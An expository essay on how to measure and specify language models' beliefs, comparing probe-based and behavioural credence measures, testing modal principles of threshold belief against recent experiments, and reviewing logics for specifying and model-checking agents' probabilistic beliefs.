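Different methods of measuring a model's beliefs can give different results. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For instance, the findings in a medical abstract might support an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer. Li and colleagues asked the model whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. According to its first-token probabilities,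 the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs. According to its stated probabilities, it did so in only 10, but it answered "yes" to both in 47. Incoherent measurements therefore don't prove that the underlying beliefs are incoherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating a representation inside a model as a belief:

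- **Accuracy**: it is mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- **Coherence**: it obeys the rules of probability, extends to logical combinations of sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity**: the same method of decoding it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model relies on it to produce text, so altering it changes the output in the way that a change of belief would.

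All four come in degrees, and accuracy is not enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence is not enough either, because a probe might detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence. If each of them has a consistent opinion on every question, the share who believe a sentence obeys the rules of probability. No test of coherence could then distinguish this share from the model's own credence.

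The coherence condition includes E, M and N, and how well a model meets it depends heavily on the margin of error allowed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate probabilities and required them to satisfy four inequalities exactly. No combination of model and subject did so in more than 0.206% of cases. Even a tiny violation counted as a failure, so the models' beliefs could still be nearly coherent.

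Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. Economists can learn a person's credences by paying for good forecasts, but they cannot pay a language model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from behaviour instead. They cite interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them makes its actions sufficiently predictable. They set aside whether this view is correct and test only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its outputs.

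Smolin and Wilder gave a model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Using two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

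The experiment also supports the idea of a threshold. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was above 1/3, while others described an equivalent bet or said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest models came close to acting exactly when the estimated credence was above a threshold. Weaker models were also more likely to act at higher credences, but they followed a threshold much less reliably.

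The threshold in these decisions depends on the stakes, whereas the logic of B keeps it fixed. The decision threshold can also be below 1/2, where D fails. This is reasonable for action, since a doctor may order a test for a disease that the patient probably does not have. Each case has only one unknown, so the experiment cannot test C, which requires combining separate beliefs.

### How well do the principles fit?

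Other experiments test models on several related claims. They were designed around the rules of probability, so matching them to modal principles is an inference. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a version of Qwen about 1,500 facts, phrasing each question in two ways. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic 50 items that compare a conjunction with one of its conjuncts.

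| Principle | Claims compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The same question in two wordings | Average difference of 0.163 in sampled confidence and 0.025 in stated confidence | Matta and colleagues |
| E, for claims equivalent given the three labels | "The label is not X" and "the label is Y or Z" | Average difference of 0.106 for Qwen3.8-27B (first token) and 0.060 for Jev | Li and colleagues |
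| M | A conjunction and one conjunct | Conjunction more probable in 0% to 10% of items, depending on the model | Cho and Koshiyama |
| M, given the three labels | "The label is X" and "the label is not Y" | First claim, or the same claim with "X or Z" as the second, ahead by over 0.05 in 14.5% of checks for Qwen3.8-27B (first token) and 8.4% for Jev | Li and colleagues |
| D at c = 1/2 | A claim and its negation | Both above 1/2 in 47 of 480 pairs for Qwen3.8-27B (stated) and 31 for Jev | Li and colleagues |

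Both figures for paraphrases are hard to interpret. Stated confidence hardly changed, mainly because the model was nearly always close to certain. Sampled confidence came from only sixteen answers per wording, so some of the difference is chance. If a model gives a particular answer half the time, its share in two sets of sixteen samples differs by 0.14 on average, even when the wording is identical. Matta and colleagues argue against chance as the explanation because, in a comparison of six models, sensitivity to wording increased with the number of samples.

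*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models' credences attach to phrasings, not propositions. If so, neighbourhood semantics is the wrong framework, because it guarantees E. The same problem arises for language agents, which combine a language model with beliefs and plans written in English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief imply that such agents can have beliefs. But if their beliefs are sentences in a file, the file can contain one sentence but not an equivalent one. A logic of awareness, which uses a list of sentences, fits this design better than a neighbourhood model.

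The results for M depend on the test. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked models about claims and more specific or more general versions of them. When asked directly, GPT-4o failed to give the more specific claim a lower probability in 34% of pairs and the more general claim a higher one in 26%. These rates overstate the violations of M, because the test counts equal probabilities as failures and M allows them.

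Matta and colleagues report that a model's sampled confidence violated a monotonicity condition on 31% of questions, but this is weak evidence against M. Their questions have two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. They count a violation when the model is more confident in the answer to the whole question than in the answer to the second step when given the director's name. This can happen without breaking any rule of probability. If a model is wrongly confident that someone else directed the film, and knows where that person was born, it can be confident about the whole question but unsure where the real director was born.

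Small errors in credence often don't affect threshold belief. A model that gives a conjunction credence 0.62 and one of its conjuncts 0.60 breaks a rule of probability, but it violates M only if the threshold c is at least 0.60 and below 0.62.

D is even more robust at high thresholds. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. For 14 of them, the two probabilities added up to between 104% and 117% on average. A model would believe both claims at c = 0.9 only if they added up to more than 180%.

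This tolerance can also hide serious errors. In the 196 pairs where Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" twice, its credences in a claim and its negation added up to less than 1. At c = 1/2 the model believes neither claim, which D permits. Strong commitment reveals more, because it requires an agent that believes neither "the label is X" nor its negation to believe "the label is X or Y", provided that Y has some chance. Qwen3.8-27B's average first-token credence in such disjunctions was about 0.43, whereas any coherent agent's would be 2/3. At higher thresholds strong commitment is not valid, so it can't be used to detect these errors.

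N requires a credence above c in every tautology. Li and colleagues did not ask Jev about tautologies, but all 4,320 of its yes-or-no answers had probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. If its credences in tautologies fall in the same range, N can hold for the belief operator B at thresholds below 0.99 but fails for the certainty operator K. Jev would then be certain of nothing, and the principles that combine a belief with a certainty would never apply to it.

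Threshold belief predicts that C will fail, but a confused system can violate C too. Evidence for a threshold would have to show that C fails where the credences predict and that M, N and D still hold. A system that overestimates the probability of conjunctions may even satisfy C by mistake, because it believes φ∧ψ when its credences in φ and ψ do not justify this. Its beliefs then look more like those of a normal logic.

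Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models' answers fit together when they have to reason about an unknown factor. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked separately for the probability that it will close, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct values are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. By the law of total probability, the first must be the weighted average of the last two:

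0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

This law is what makes the sure-thing principle, or reasoning by cases, valid for threshold belief.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by a mean of 1.5 percentage points from the average implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Errors of this size would violate the sure-thing principle only when the credences were close to the threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse, especially when the target was a conjunction of several claims. Its direct answers tended to be too high relative to its other answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be too low. Longer reasoning about the same question did not change how coherent the answers were.

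Threshold belief is a reasonable approximation for the strongest models in the situations Potash tested. It fits weaker models less well, and it can fail badly for first-token probabilities.

### Specifying what an agent should believe

A specification does not have to match what current systems do. Scientist AI, a design by the research organisation LawZero, includes a predictor that learns to assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language. As Potash explains, the predictor's training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities. A predictor that fully met this objective would satisfy E, M and N at every threshold below 1 but could violate C.

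Designers of software agents have more often used a normal logic to specify beliefs. In *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents*, De Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek (2007) object that an agent in such a logic cannot distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a single, almost negligible counterexample, because in both cases it fails to believe the claim. Their alternative has an operator for "the probability of φ is above x" for every rational x from 0 to 1, but the agent's credences must come from a fixed finite set.

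F must include 0 and 1. It must also include 1 − x for each x in F, and the sum of any two members if that sum is at most 1. The values must therefore be evenly spaced, as in 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With the values in this example, a credence above 0.8 must be at least 0.9.

A computer can decide whether any agent could satisfy a specification in this logic:

1. Rewrite the specification so that no probability operator is inside another. This is always possible, because the agent has the same credences at every world.
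2. List all combinations of truth values for the atomic sentences, and treat the probability of each combination as an unknown.
3. Turn every requirement into an inequality between sums of these unknowns.
4. Have a constraint solver look for values in F that satisfy all the inequalities.

De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has two packages, one of which contains a bomb. The robot can defuse the bomb only by dunking the package that contains it in a toilet, and each dunking has a 0.1 chance of clogging the toilet. The specification requires a credence of at least 0.8 that the bomb is harmless and the toilet is clear.

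If the robot dunks neither package, the bomb stays live. If it dunks one, its credence that the bomb is harmless is only 0.5. If it dunks both, it is certain that the bomb is harmless and has credence 0.8 that the toilet is clear. The procedure therefore finds that dunking both packages is the only option consistent with the specification.

The bound of 0.8 comes from adding the two uncertainties of 0.1. If the dunkings were independent, the credence would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is not a multiple of 0.1. Rounding is harmless here, but it can make a sensible specification unsatisfiable. Suppose a specification requires a credence of at least 1/3 in each of three horses winning a race that only one can win. The smallest multiple of 0.1 that is high enough is 0.4, and three credences of 0.4 add up to more than 1. The procedure would reject the specification, although an agent with a credence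 of exactly 1/3 in each horse satisfies it.

In return, the finite set makes the logic compact, meaning that a set of requirements is satisfiable if every finite part of it is. The logic of the graded operators Lᵣ is not compact when credences can take any value. For example, a credence cannot be below 1/2 and also at least r for every r below 1/2, but it can meet any finite number of these requirements. If credences come in tenths, the two requirements "at least 0.45" and "below 0.5" are enough to conflict, because no tenth satisfies both.

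The procedure still requires a lot of computation. Each additional atomic sentence doubles the number of unknowns, and solving the constraints is a form of integer programming, which is NP-complete. The logic also covers only one agent, which is always certain of its own credences.

### Checking an agent against a specification

Model checking tests whether a particular agent meets a specification, given a model that lists the agent's possible worlds and credences, whereas the decision procedure tests whether any agent could meet it. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified* gives a model-checking algorithm for a language that can express any linear inequality between an agent's credences, and can therefore define threshold belief.

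One of their examples shows how the check works. An urn holds one marble, which is equally likely to be white or black. Mr A looks at it while Mrs B watches him, and then he adds a white marble. Mrs B draws one of the two marbles at random, and it is white, which leaves three equally likely worlds. The marble left in the urn is white in two of them and black in the third. Mr A knows its colour because he saw the original marble, but Mrs B cannot tell the three worlds apart.

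Suppose a designer wants to know whether Mrs B believes that the remaining marble is white, with c = 0.6. The algorithm first finds the two worlds where the marble is white. Then, at each world, it adds up the credence Mrs B gives those two. The total is always 2/3, so she believes the marble is white at every world, including the one where Mr A is certain that it is black. If the specification requires that she never believe something Mr A is certain is false, this world is the counterexample.

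For longer sentences, the algorithm evaluates the innermost parts first and stores each result, so it never evaluates the same part twice. The number of steps is at most proportional to |φ|² × |W|³, where |φ| is the length of the sentence and |W| is the number of worlds. This is polynomial in the size of the model, but the model may be very large. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a million worlds, which makes |W|³ about 10¹⁸.

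Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber also let sentences describe what would be true after events such as looking into the urn or drawing a marble. With at least two agents and a choice between events, model checking becomes PSPACE-complete. A prototype program can check and update models.

A developer can check a mathematical model of how an agent should reason, but the results apply to a neural network only if the network's credences match the model. A language model does not come with a list of worlds and credences, so experiments like Potash's are needed to find out whether they match.

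### Do credences make threshold belief redundant?

If an agent has a full probability model, its credences determine every threshold belief. The converse is false, as Eva and Tom showed. Credences can also take far less memory than beliefs, and van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's algorithm handles them directly. A logic of threshold belief may therefore seem pointless for describing such an agent.

The main reply is that a requirement is easier to state than a full set of credences. The robot's owner can demand a credence of 0.8 in a safe outcome without deciding how probable everything else should be. Many automated systems also act on thresholds. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that flags a claim when the probability of "yes" is high enough.

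People may also find words easier to use than numbers. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues suggest modelling nine verbal grades, from "impossible" to "certain", with a set F of nine values. Such grades are useful for communication only if the numbers behind them match what people mean. But the conditions on F force the values to be multiples of 1/8, so "extremely unlikely" would mean a probability of 12.5%, the chance of rolling a particular number on an eight-sided die.

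Auditing gives less support to threshold belief. If an auditor sees only the beliefs, Qwen3.8-27B's "no" to both a claim and its negation looks like suspended judgement, but the credences make the error obvious. The size of an inconsistency also helps an auditor find unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones. In Potash's experiment, each model's direct answers were on average between 2.2 and 4.8 times further from the truth when they differed widely from the model's other answers than when they nearly agreed with them.

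Threshold belief is thus most useful for stating requirements and reporting conclusions, provided that the credences remain available for checking. But the credences can depend on the form of the question. Jev's yes-or-no probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average from the probability it gave the same label in a multiple-choice question, so a threshold that works well for one form may produce different beliefs when a developer applies it to the other.
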